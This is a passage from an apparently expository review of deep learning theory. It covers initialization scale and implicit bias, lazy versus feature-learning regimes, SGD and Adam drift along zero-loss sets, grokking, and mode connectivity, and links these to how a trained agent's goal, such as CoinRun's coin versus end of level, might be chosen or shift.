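where sinh(z) = (exp(z) − exp(−z))/2. The flow ends when the prediction reaches 1, which happens when sinh(A) + 2 sinh(2A) = 1/(2α²).

| Starting value α | Final A | Final u₂ | Final v₂ | Final w₁ | Final w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 10.01 | 9.99 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.099 | 1.105 | 0.905 | 0.199 | 0.400 |
| 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.683 | 0.015 | 0.067 | 0.467 |
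| 0.01 | 4.26 | 0.705 | 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.496 |

As α shrinks towards zero, the end point tends to (0, 0.5). On the new input (1, 0), the prediction equals w₁, so it is 0.20 for α = 10, 0.07 for α = 0.1 and 0 in the limit. Every run has the same loss surface and reaches zero loss, so the learned functions differ only because the starting values do.

With α = 10, each parameter changes by at most 0.1%, so the growth rates stay nearly constant and the two weights end in the same ratio as the inputs, 1 to 2. Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest sum of squares. With a small α, the parameters must grow many times over. Because u₂ grows at twice the exponential rate of u₁, u₂ fits the data almost entirely while u₁ is still small. As α approaches 0, the final weights approach (0, 0.5), which has the smallest sum of absolute values among the weights that fit.

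Woodworth and colleagues proved the general version for any number of inputs and examples. If gradient flow from this kind of start reaches zero loss, it ends at the fitting weights that minimize

α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For small z, q is close to z²/4, which favours a small sum of squares. For large z, it grows only slightly faster than |z|, which favours weights that are mostly zero.

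The relative sizes of the starting parameters also affect where training ends, but only when the parameters are large. If u₁ and v₁ start at 20 while u₂ and v₂ start at 10, the model ends near (0.5, 0.25) and predicts 0.5 for the input (1, 0). If we keep the same proportions but shrink all four values towards zero, the end point still tends to (0, 0.5).

### Very wide networks whose weights barely move

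A wide network can behave like the model with α = 10. In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) studied a layer of m ReLU neurons. The network adds or subtracts each neuron's value, then divides the total by √m to get its output. With 10,000 neurons, the divisor is 100. If every neuron's value changes by 0.01 and all the changes push the output the same way, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01/100 = 1. A large change in the output therefore needs only a tiny change in each neuron.

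For such small changes, the output is nearly linear in the parameters:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting point. The entries of the gradient ∇f(θ₀, x) act as fixed features of the input x, and training only chooses how much weight to give each one. The *neural tangent kernel* K(x, x′) is the product ∇f(θ₀, x) · ∇f(θ₀, x′). It measures how much a training step on the example x′ changes the output for x.

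Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, this kernel approaches a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting parameters. It then stays constant during training. With squared loss, gradient flow ends at the function

f(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − y₀).

Here f₀ is the starting function, y₀ lists its outputs on the training inputs, and y lists the correct answers. The vector k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each training input. The matrix K contains the kernel values between every pair of training inputs and must be invertible. Of all the fits that the fixed features allow, this one requires the smallest change in the parameters.

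In the four-parameter model, the starting kernel is 8α² times the dot product of the two inputs. The dot product is 1 for (1, 0) with (1, 2), and 5 for (1, 2) with itself. The factor 8α² cancels, so the formula predicts an output of 1/5 for the input (1, 0) for every α. This prediction is correct for α = 10 and slightly too high for α = 1, but it is three times the actual output for α = 0.1, where the kernel changes during training.

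A similar formula describes how fast the error shrinks during training. Jacot and colleagues split the error into components, each of which shrinks at its own exponential rate. For 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set, the three fastest rates were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The second component takes about 42 times as long to shrink as the first, even though nothing in the loss landscape blocks it.

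### How wide is wide enough

Du and colleagues proved convergence at a finite width by showing that small weight changes and a quickly falling error reinforce each other. If the weights move little, few ReLU neurons switch on or off for any training example, so the kernel matrix stays close to its starting value and the error keeps falling exponentially. This fast decrease in turn limits how far the weights move. The distance that each neuron's weights travel is at most proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of neurons, so quadrupling m halves this bound.

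The argument works if no two training inputs are parallel and the width is at least of order N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). Here N is the number of examples, λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix, which sets the slowest rate of training, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, N⁶ alone is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. Nguyen's theorem on connected sublevel sets needs 50,001 neurons for the same data. Du and colleagues used simple estimates and expected that the width requirement could be lowered.

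Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended such guarantees to deep ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, and to SGD. The required width grows polynomially with the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. They showed that near a random start, the squared gradient norm is at least proportional to the loss, so that region contains no saddle points or bad local minima. The flat bad minima of ReLU networks still exist at these widths, but outside the region where training stays in their analysis. The paper acknowledges that its polynomials are quite large and that practical training often leaves the region.

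These results prove claim 4, that training reaches low loss in feasible time. The formula for the end point also settles claim 5, which concerns the particular solution training reaches. That solution depends on the training procedure as well as the starting point. Du and colleagues point out that a wide enough network reaches zero loss whether we train only its hidden weights or only its output weights, but the two procedures learn different functions.

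### The scale matters more than the width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this behaviour *lazy training* and showed that it does not require a neural network, or even many parameters. Almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and we multiply that output by a large enough constant. They compare how fast the features change with how fast the loss falls, using the ratio

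κ = (starting error × curvature of the output) / (slope of the output)².

Training is lazy when κ is much smaller than 1. In the four-parameter model, the starting error is 1, the largest curvature is 4 and the squared slope is 40α², so κ = 1/(10α²). This gives κ = 0.001 for α = 10, 0.1 for α = 1 and 10 for α = 0.1. In the table, the end point begins to shift as κ stops being small.

In a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, the output is a sum over the neurons, divided by a factor that sets its scale. Dividing by √m makes a wide network lazy. If we divide by m instead, the output is an average, so with 10,000 neurons each neuron's contribution has to change by about 1 to change the output by 1. The neurons then respond to different inputs after training than before, which is called *feature learning*. Fang, Dong and Zhang (2020) compare the two limits in *Mathematical Models of Overparameterized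 Neural Networks* and consider the averaged one more realistic for practical networks.

### Convergence when the neurons move

The *mean-field* regime is the limit in which the network is an average over infinitely many neurons. The network's state is then the distribution of weights across neurons. The output is an average over this distribution, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in the distribution. Gradient flow can still stall at a bad distribution because it has to move each neuron's weights continuously and cannot remove neurons in one place and create them in another.

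Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, proved that this does not happen under certain conditions. The starting neurons must be spread widely enough, and each neuron's contribution must scale in proportion to a power of some or all of its parameters, a property called *homogeneity*. If gradient flow then converges, its limit has the lowest possible loss. This is because at any distribution with a higher loss where the flow stalls, neurons with certain weights would lower the loss if they had more influence. The initial spread persists during training, so some neurons are always close to those weights, and homogeneity allows their contribution to grow until the flow escapes.

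This theorem guarantees less than the kernel results. It assumes that the flow converges, gives no rate, and applies only in the limit of infinite width, although small experiments by Chizat and Bach showed similar behaviour with a reasonable number of neurons. It also does not identify which function the flow converges to, because many distributions can fit a finite training set exactly and the theorem allows any of them.

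Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) extends the approach to non-homogeneous activations and represents transformer attention heads as distributions. It cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that the training loss falls exponentially in wide two-layer networks with mean-field scaling. That proof keeps the output weights fixed and requires linearly independent training inputs, so there can be no more examples than input dimensions. It is harder to also train vector-valued output weights, because they can change direction and push the hidden neurons away from a descent direction.

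Determining which function training produces has proved harder still. According to *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026), much less is known about both convergence and implicit bias in the mean-field regime than in the kernel regime. Gradient descent does not always end at the zero-loss point nearest its start. In the four-parameter model with α = 0.1, that nearest point has weights of about (0.026, 0.487), but gradient flow ends at (0.067, 0.467). *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the minimum-norm fit and the end point of gradient flow differ in general outside the kernel regime. A penalty on the weights, or on their distance from the start, also selects a different solution from the one gradient flow finds.

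Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review *dynamical mean-field theories*, which follow how the features evolve during training. The equations of these theories must be solved consistently over all of training, whereas the kernel formula needs only the starting kernel. Huang and Deng add that whether the change from lazy to feature-learning behaviour is sharp or gradual depends on the model.

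### What lazy networks fail to learn

Woodworth and colleagues demonstrated a drawback of lazy training with a table of 100 numbers, each the product of one value for its row and one for its column. They trained a model on 60 of the numbers. When training started from large weights, the model fitted those 60, but its entries for the other 40 stayed at their initial values. When training started from small weights, the model learned the pattern and approximately filled in the missing numbers.

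Larger networks show a milder version of this effect. In an experiment on MNIST with 5,000 hidden neurons, every network reached 100% training accuracy, but test error was about 1.4% with small starting weights and 2.4% with large ones. Training only the output layer gave 2.7%, so the lazy networks gained little from training their hidden neurons. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional image classifiers also performed worse as they became lazier, and concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

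Small starting weights also have a drawback, because they place the network near a saddle, which a deep network can take very long to escape. Woodworth and colleagues found that the standard initialization put their networks close to the border between the two regimes, where they generalized well and still trained easily. Neither limit exactly describes a network near this border.

Different random initializations of the same size can lead to similar networks. Fang and colleagues observe that two random initializations with the same training procedure generally give similar predictions on test data. However, test data usually resemble the training data, so this is little evidence that the networks would also agree on inputs where two possible goals require different actions.

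### Fixed features and learned goals

The end point is easiest to compute in the lazy regime because the features do not change. Training then reduces to linear regression, which has a unique solution nearest the start. Once the features change, the kernel and the end point both depend on the path training has taken. The end point can then be computed exactly only for special models, such as the one with four parameters.

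If a lazy network starts with zero output, its output on any new input after training is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights set by a kernel that was fixed before training. Such a network can still act as if it had a goal, but training has not built a new internal representation of that goal, so the formula does not apply to a network that forms one during training. The mean-field theorem can apply to such a network, but it does not determine which of several goals that fit the data the network will acquire.

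The four-parameter model illustrates how the choice might go. Suppose its two inputs are cues that always appear together in training, like the coin and the end of the level in CoinRun, and the second cue is twice as strong. A model with a large initialization relies on both cues, while one with a very small initialization relies almost entirely on the stronger one. When only the weaker cue is present, the first model outputs 0.2 and the second outputs almost 0. Real agents have many more cues and learn their own features, so this does not predict which cue they would follow.

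The reachability constraint holds despite these convergence results. Gradient flow lowers the loss at every moment until it stops, and in the small-start runs u₂ grows because this reduces the error from the beginning. Once a run reaches zero loss, it moves further along the zero-loss set only if something else, such as label noise, drives it.

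## Drift of SGD along the set of zero-loss solutions

A network can keep changing after it fits its training data perfectly. If a fresh random error is added to the correct answers at every step, SGD moves slowly along the zero-loss set towards points where the loss surface is flatter. In the two-input model of the previous section, this drift shifts the model's reliance from one cue to the other, while the average fit stays the same.

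### How many dimensions the set has

SGD can drift along the zero-loss set only if the solutions in it are not isolated points. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that for a network with one output, D parameters and N training examples, where D is larger than N, the zero-loss set is in general a smooth manifold of dimension D − N, meaning a curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent without corners or crossings. Each example imposes one equation, which removes one dimension.

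For example, a network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 1,201 parameters (1,100 weights and 101 biases). With 50 training examples, its zero-loss set has dimension 1,201 − 50 = 1,151. With three outputs, the network has 1,403 parameters and each example gives three equations, so the dimension is 1,403 − 150 = 1,253.

The qualifier "in general" is needed because the zero-loss set can cross itself for exceptional data. If the correct answer in the two-parameter model ab is 0, the zero-loss set consists of the two axes, which cross at the origin. Changing the answer to 0.001 turns the set into the smooth curve ab = 0.001. Cooper's proof uses Sard's theorem, which implies that an arbitrarily small change to the correct answers can always remove such crossings.

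The theorem requires a smooth activation function and allows the set to be empty or disconnected. Cooper proved that the set is not empty for certain smoothed versions of ReLU if the last hidden layer has more than N neurons. A follow-up, *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020), predicts that solutions exist at much smaller widths. The count does not always hold for ReLU itself. Şimşek and colleagues cite a 2019 construction of an overparameterized ReLU network with isolated global minima.

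Cooper also counted the directions in which the loss curves. The *Hessian* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues measure the curvature in a set of perpendicular directions. At a typical zero-loss point, N eigenvalues are positive and the other D − N are zero, so the loss of the one-output network above curves in 50 of these directions and is flat in the other 1,151. The eigenvalues sum to the *trace* of the Hessian, a common measure of how sharp a minimum is.

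A solution set with so many dimensions is easy to reach. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) ask how many dimensions a random plane needs to meet the solution set with probability one. For a linear model with one training example, one dimension is enough, however many parameters the model has. Where training ends within the set matters more than reaching it, because most zero-loss networks generalize poorly (*Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks*, 2023).

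### How noise becomes drift

The two-parameter loss ½(1 + y²)x² illustrates the mechanism. Its zero-loss solutions form the line x = 0, the floor of a valley whose walls are steeper where y is further from zero. The slope in the y direction is yx², which is 0.01 at both (0.1, 1) and (−0.1, 1). If noise moves the parameters off the floor to either side at y = 1, gradient descent moves x back towards 0 and also lowers y slightly. The noise in x cancels on average, but the small decreases in y add up, so the parameters drift towards y = 0, where the valley is widest.

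With learning rate η, gradient descent takes about 1/η steps to reach the floor. The kicks and the pull then balance at a typical distance of order √η, so x² is of order η. The slope in y is also of order η, so each step changes y by order η², and moving noticeably along the floor takes about 1/η² steps. For η = 0.01, reaching the floor takes about 100 steps and moving along it about 10,000, apart from constant factors.

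*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proved an early theorem about this drift. It applies to squared loss with *label noise*, a fresh random error added to the correct answer at each step. The theorem concerns the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the parameters, averaged over the training examples. At zero loss, this quantity equals the trace of the Hessian up to a constant factor. If some direction along the zero-loss set reduces it, SGD with learning rate η very probably moves a distance of order η^0.4 within η^(−1.6) steps and reduces it. If there is no such direction, SGD stays close to where it was.

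For η = 10⁻⁵, this means 100 million steps for a movement of order 0.01. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, point out that such movements are too small to affect the model's predictions. They joined many short stretches of this kind into a longer path. Under smoothness and other technical conditions, SGD with label noise comes close to a point where the gradient of

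L + λR, with λ = ησ²/B,

is nearly zero. Here L is the training loss, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, B is the batch size, and R is a penalty on sharpness. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the Hessian's trace. Larger learning rates penalize the steepest directions more heavily. If the learning rate times the curvature in some direction is 1.9, just below the limit of 2 at which gradient descent becomes unstable, that direction's penalty is about three times as large as the small-rate formula gives.

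*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes SGD's whole path along the zero-loss set over a number of steps of order 1/η², in the limit of small learning rate η. With label noise, the randomness averages out, and the path becomes gradient flow on the trace of the Hessian, confined to the zero-loss set. If the noise is instead equally strong in every direction, the parameters also wander randomly along the set, and the drift lowers the product of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues instead of their sum.

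Wang, Malladi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* that momentum, which averages recent gradients, does not change SGD's dynamics along the zero-loss set when the learning rates with and without it are small and matched.

### The two-input example with noisy labels

In this model, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and the only training example is x = (1, 2) with correct answer 1. Training from α = 0.1 without noise ended at w = (0.07, 0.47). We now vary the correct answer randomly by ±0.5 at each step, so σ = 0.5, and set η = 0.01. As in Li, Wang and Arora's paper, the loss has a factor of ½, which halves the gradient but doesn't change the solutions.

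An upward error multiplies u₁ by 1.01 and u₂ by 1.02, because the second input is twice as large. A downward error multiplies them by 0.99 and 0.98. Together, one error of each kind multiplies u₁ by 0.9999 and u₂ by 0.9996. The output is now slightly too low, so the gradient raises both parameters, u₂ at twice the proportional rate of u₁. But u₂ had shrunk four times as much, so overall u₁ grows and u₂ shrinks.

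To find the weights after many steps, let r be the output minus the noisy answer. Each step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηxᵢr and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηxᵢr, so it multiplies the product uᵢvᵢ by 1 − 4η²xᵢ²r². Near zero loss, r² averages about σ². After t steps the product is therefore about α² exp(−qxᵢ²), where q ≈ 4η²σ²t. The ratio uᵢ/vᵢ is still exp(xᵢA), as it was without noise. Together these give

wᵢ = 2α² exp(−qxᵢ²) sinh(xᵢA),

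and the condition w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 determines A.

| Steps after reaching zero loss | q | w₁, the prediction for (1, 0) | w₂ | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 7.75 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 7.30 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 6.39 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 5.07 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 4.24 |
| 46,000 | 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.08 |

Over 46,000 steps, A rises from 1.92 to 9.19 and the prediction for the new input (1, 0) rises from 0.07 to 0.98. The prediction for the training input stays at 1 on average, but the noise makes it fluctuate, at first with a standard deviation of about 0.1. These fluctuations speed up the drift by a few per cent. SGD takes only a little over 100 steps to first reach a near-perfect fit.

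The drift moves toward (1, 0), where the trace is lowest, at 4. Small starting weights had led the model to rely almost entirely on the stronger cue, and label noise reverses this. The size of the starting weights also stops mattering. A run from α = 1 first fits the data at (0.20, 0.40), but according to the formula, it is within 0.001 of (1, 0) after the same 46,000 steps.

Li, Wang and Arora proved a general version for models of this type with d inputs, of which only κ affect the output. From almost any starting point, SGD with label noise converges to the correct weights using on the order of κ ln d examples, while gradient descent in the lazy regime needs on the order of d. For instance, with 10,000 inputs and 1,000 examples, the expected squared error of gradient descent in the lazy regime is at least 90% of that of a model that always predicts zero.

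### Larger networks, with and without noise

Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on 12 points in one dimension. Without label noise, five random starts gave five clearly different curves, all with zero training error. With label noise, ten starts gave simple curves close to straight lines between neighbouring points. In one comparison, the fitted curve was about 5.2 long without noise and 4.3 with it. Training with noise first produced a near-perfect fit, and the curve then became simpler over a much longer time.

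Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise could improve image classifiers that generalize poorly. They started a ResNet18 at two points with 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The second came from a network first trained to memorize random labels, as in the experiment of Liu and colleagues, and had 48%. They then continued training while randomizing each label with probability 0.2. From the first point, test accuracy rose to the level that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start, and from the second it came within 1% of that level. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian fell.

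These networks moved because the label noise persisted at zero loss. With squared loss, the noise from random batches disappears there, so without label noise the two-input model would stay at (0.07, 0.47) under SGD.

Blanc and colleagues note that adding label noise of ±δ is equivalent to training on two copies of each example, one with answer y + δ and one with y − δ. No model can fit both copies, so the gradients on single examples never all vanish. They suggest, but do not prove, that ordinary data that are hard to fit might have a similar effect. Text in which the same words have several possible continuations might be an example.

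Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which the noise from random batches makes SGD cycle forever instead of settling at a point, because the sharpness measure that SGD reduces changes as the parameters move. SGD does not drift towards flatter points if only the output weights are trained, because the output is then linear in the trained weights and the Hessian is the same everywhere.

### Adam drifts differently

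Most large networks are trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, proved that under label noise Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas SGD lowers the sum of the entries themselves, which is the trace. The drift again takes on the order of 1/η² steps.

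In their two-parameter example, the zero-loss points form an ellipse. SGD moves to the flattest points, at the tips of the ellipse, while Adam settles closer to an axis, where one parameter is nearly zero. This bias toward small parameters helped Adam recover sparse linear functions from less data than SGD needed. It did not help in deep matrix factorization, where the simple solutions are low-rank matrices, which need not have many zero entries.

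In the two-input model, the choice of optimizer can determine which cue the model ends up using. Adam's scaling gives every parameter noise of the same absolute size, so the smallest parameters receive the most noise relative to their size. Once v₁ and v₂ are close to zero, Adam's sharpness measure is 2(u₁ + 2u₂). Along the zero-loss set, this is highest where u₁ = u₂, so the drift shrinks the smaller of the two. After training from α = 0.1, u₁ is 0.26 and u₂ is 0.68. Adam should therefore take the model towards (0, 0.5), where the prediction for (1, 0) is 0, while SGD takes it towards (1, 0), where that prediction is 1.

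This is an extrapolation from the theorem, which assumes a smooth, bounded zero-loss set and no weight penalty. The theorem also requires Adam's running average of squared gradients to change over a number of steps of order 1/η², where η is the learning rate. For a learning rate of 0.001, that is about a million steps, much longer than in common practice.

### Grokking

In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early but starts to perform well on new data only much later. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, describe this using two low-loss regions, one containing the networks that fit the training half of a data set and the other containing those that fit the held-out half. The network first enters the part of the training region outside the held-out region, and later moves into the overlap.

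They trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers modulo 97. Half of the 9,409 possible sums were in the training set. They used the whole training set at every step and applied no weight penalty. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 1,000 steps, but the training loss kept falling. It went from about 0.002 to 0.0002 by the time accuracy on the held-out sums approached 99%.

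This movement differs from the drift under label noise. The loss was cross-entropy, which still has a gradient when every answer is correct, so the network could keep lowering its training loss. Using the whole training set at each step removed the noise from random batches, but dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, still added some noise. Grokking of this kind is compatible with the reachability constraint, because the training loss was still falling overall.

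Tian and colleagues then changed only how they split the data. They put a + b and b + a in the same set, so the network could no longer answer a held-out sum by memorizing the same sum with its terms swapped. The training set was the same size, but grokking did not occur in any of ten runs with different seeds and splits.

Grokking depended on how many different sums the training set covered, counting a + b and b + a as one. A random split covers about 75% of them and the symmetric split covers 50%. Grokking appeared between 64% and 70% coverage when the size of a random training set was varied, and between 65% and 68% when the symmetric split was gradually relaxed.

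The title's causal claim is stronger than this evidence supports. A network that fits only the training half is outside the held-out region by definition, so the geometric picture partly restates the definition of grokking. The researchers also could not measure the regions' volumes and inferred their overlap from the outcomes of training runs. The symmetric split does show, however, that training can keep lowering the loss without reaching a particular solution in the low-loss region. A network that adds correctly has low loss on any training half, but training did not find one in 150,000 steps.

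### Flatness and learned goals

Drift under label noise violates the reachability constraint as usually stated, because the steps along the zero-loss set do not improve the training loss. A similar constraint still applies. On average, the parameters move as if SGD were minimizing L + λR, so a change that does not reduce the loss has to reduce sharpness. The drift therefore does not help build a mechanism that lowers neither until it is complete. Noise that also moves the parameters randomly along the set can take them through steps that reduce neither the loss nor sharpness, but it does not push them towards any particular mechanism.

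Drift weakens the argument that an agent will keep the first goal it learns as long as that goal still fits the data. In the two-input model, reliance on the stronger cue disappeared even though it fitted the data perfectly. An agent's goal could change in the same way while its training score stayed flat for a long time.

Knowing that training favours flat solutions is not enough to predict the new goal. SGD came to rely on the first cue only because that cue had the smaller numerical value. Dividing the second cue by 4 would preserve its information but make the flattest solution rely on it instead. Sharpness can also differ between networks that behave identically. In the model ab with target 1 and loss ½(ab − 1)², the trace of the Hessian at zero loss is a² + b², which is 2 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Drift from the second point to the first would not change the model's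 behaviour.

For the CoinRun agent, we would need to compare the sharpness of networks that seek the coin with the sharpness of networks that seek the end of the level, using the measure of sharpness that fits the optimizer and its noise. The experiments on drift measured test accuracy, recovery of known functions and the shape of fitted curves, but not the goals that networks learned.

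## Low-loss paths found between separately trained networks

Nguyen's theorem on connected sublevel sets requires a layer with more neurons than there are training examples, and few practical networks have one. Experimenters have therefore tested connectedness directly by training a network twice from different random starts and searching for a path between the two trained networks along which the loss stays low. Such paths exist between many image classifiers, a property known as *mode connectivity*. For language models with billions of parameters, the loss still rises along the paths found so far, slightly for some pairs and sharply for others.

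### The loss barrier

The *loss barrier* measures this rise. It is the largest amount by which the loss at any point on the straight line between two networks exceeds the value interpolated from the losses at the two ends. Two networks have *linear mode connectivity* if there is no barrier on the line between them.

Two networks with zero loss can have a barrier on the straight line between them, as in the two-neuron network with loss (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)². Network A has (a₁, b₁) = (1, 1) and (a₂, b₂) = (0, 0), and network B has these values swapped. Both have zero loss. At a fraction t of the way from A to B, the first neuron contributes (1 − t)² and the second t², so the loss is 4t²(1 − t)². The barrier is therefore ¼, reached at t = ½.

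A path with one bend avoids this barrier and keeps the loss at zero. It goes straight from A to the point where the first neuron is (2, 0) and the second is (1, 1), then straight to B. On the first piece, the contributions are 1 − s² and s², which always add up to 1. On the second piece, b₁ is zero, so shrinking a₁ has no effect.

We can also exchange the two neurons of B. The network still computes the same function, but its parameters now equal those of A, so the barrier disappears. The line then ends at a relabelled copy of B.

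### Curves, strings and matched neurons

Garipov and colleagues (2018) joined two trained networks with a curve and used an optimizer to choose its bend. They kept the two ends fixed, sampled random points on the curve, and moved the bend to reduce the loss at those points. Draxler and colleagues (2018) placed a string of intermediate networks between the two ends and trained them with SGD, adding more until the whole string had low loss. Both groups reported paths between image classifiers along which the loss stayed nearly constant.

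Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues had trouble reproducing these results in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2026). The training script that Garipov's group released uses the same random seed in every run unless the user changes it, so two runs start from identical weights and end close together. When Tian's group applied the method to two VGG16 networks trained with different seeds, the training loss along the curve exceeded 1.15, half the loss of an untrained network. Four runs of Draxler's method on a small ResNet peaked at losses between 0.52 and 1.65, compared with 0.03 in the original paper.

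The script's default does not prove that the 2018 experiments used identical seeds. *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2024) also reports experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST that support the existence of low-loss paths with a single bend.

Entezari and colleagues (2021) conjectured that the order of the neurons accounts for the barriers on straight lines, and that after suitable reordering, the networks that SGD finds all lie in one basin. A layer of 512 neurons has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders, too many to try. Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) instead paired neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights, one layer at a time. They also tried pairing neurons with similar outputs, and adjusting the order to lower the loss along the line. Their methods removed the barrier between some modified ResNets.

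Very wide networks may not need their neurons reordered. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) describes earlier experiments with networks of 8,192 neurons per hidden layer and VGG-11 networks widened sixteenfold. Straight low-loss paths joined these networks once the experimenters had corrected the scale of the outputs. In the mixed network, the weights from each original produce almost no output from the other's signals, so the two originals operate almost independently. With three layers, the halfway network outputs one eighth of the sum of the two originals' outputs, which is a quarter of their average.

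Rescaling the last layer corrects this and turns the line into a curved path between the original networks rather than between relabelled copies. A low barrier therefore does not imply that two networks compute their answers in the same way.

### Why fewer than N neurons can be enough

Paths between particular trained networks can exist at widths well below Nguyen's N + 1. In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) explain some of these paths by *dropout stability*. A network is ε-dropout stable if, from any hidden layer upwards, we can switch off at least half the neurons in each layer and rescale the rest without raising the loss by more than ε. They prove that a path joins any two such ReLU networks, and that the loss along it exceeds the higher of the two networks' losses by at most ε. The definition of dropout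 stability does not involve the number of training examples.

With one hidden layer and a convex loss, the construction resembles the neuron-copying proof for width N + 1. Suppose that networks A and B have 100 neurons each and that 50 are enough for either:

1. Move A's output weights in a straight line until only its 50 essential neurons contribute. By convexity, the loss rises by at most ε.
2. Give the 50 idle neurons the incoming weights of B's essential neurons.
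3. Move the output weights in a straight line from A's 50 neurons to B's 50. By convexity, the loss stays at or below the higher of its values at the two ends of this step.
4. Use the neurons that are now idle to put B's neurons in their original places, then reverse the first step for B.

Shevchenko and Mondelli, in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019), explain why SGD should produce dropout-stable networks. They divide the output by the number of neurons, as in the mean-field regime. With this scaling, the trained neurons in a wide network behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, so half of them give nearly the same average as all of them. If the neurons' contributions have a standard deviation of 1, keeping a random half of 10,000 neurons changes the average by about 0.01. *Mean-field analysis for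 heavy ball methods* (2022) extends the result to training with momentum. Both results apply to trained networks, whereas Nguyen's theorem covers every point in a sublevel set.

Dropout stability often fails at ordinary widths. In *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021) tested networks with two hidden layers of equal width. Dropout stability required about 2,000 neurons per layer on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 even networks with 3,000 were far from dropout-stable. Their theorem guarantees low-loss paths at about 200 neurons per layer for MNIST and 500 for CIFAR-10, because it allows the later layers to be refitted, not just rescaled, after neurons are removed.

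These widths are close to the square root of N, as the theory predicts. Two adjacent layers of √N neurons have N weights between them, one for each training example. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, √N is about 224.

Lin and colleagues obtain a width condition that depends on the target instead of the data. Their teacher sums M ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors, and their students sum m ReLU neurons. A path with one bend connects two randomly drawn zero-loss students with probability at least 1 − M(1 − 1/M²)^(m − 2M), which is about 98.9% for M = 4 and m = 100. As in the earlier teacher–student experiments, all zero-loss students compute the same function. SGD does not draw students uniformly, and in experiments it favoured solutions in which only a few neurons had large weights.

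### Curved paths in newer architectures

Tian and colleagues' own method moves from one trained network to the other in thousands of small steps. Each step shifts some of the layers slightly towards the destination, typically by 0.1% of the remaining distance, and then trains the network briefly until its loss is low again. Before and after this training, the method rescales each layer's weights to their original spread. The rescaling matters because averaging unrelated weights shrinks them. For example, the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length of about 0.71.

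The order in which the layers were moved mattered most. Moving all the layers together worked for a small digit classifier but failed for ResNet18, so the method usually starts near the input and adds layers in stages. It connected at least ten pairs of networks for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10, including a small transformer. For ResNet18, the highest training loss was about 0.04, and further tuning kept the loss along one path below 0.006. The search took 21 hours on an H100 GPU. Test loss rose along the ResNet18 paths, although training loss stayed low.

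Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, adapted the method to two models that are not classifiers: a DDPM, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise in stages, and NanoCLIP, which matches photographs with captions. They changed the order of the layers and used Adam instead of SGD to bring the loss back down after each step.

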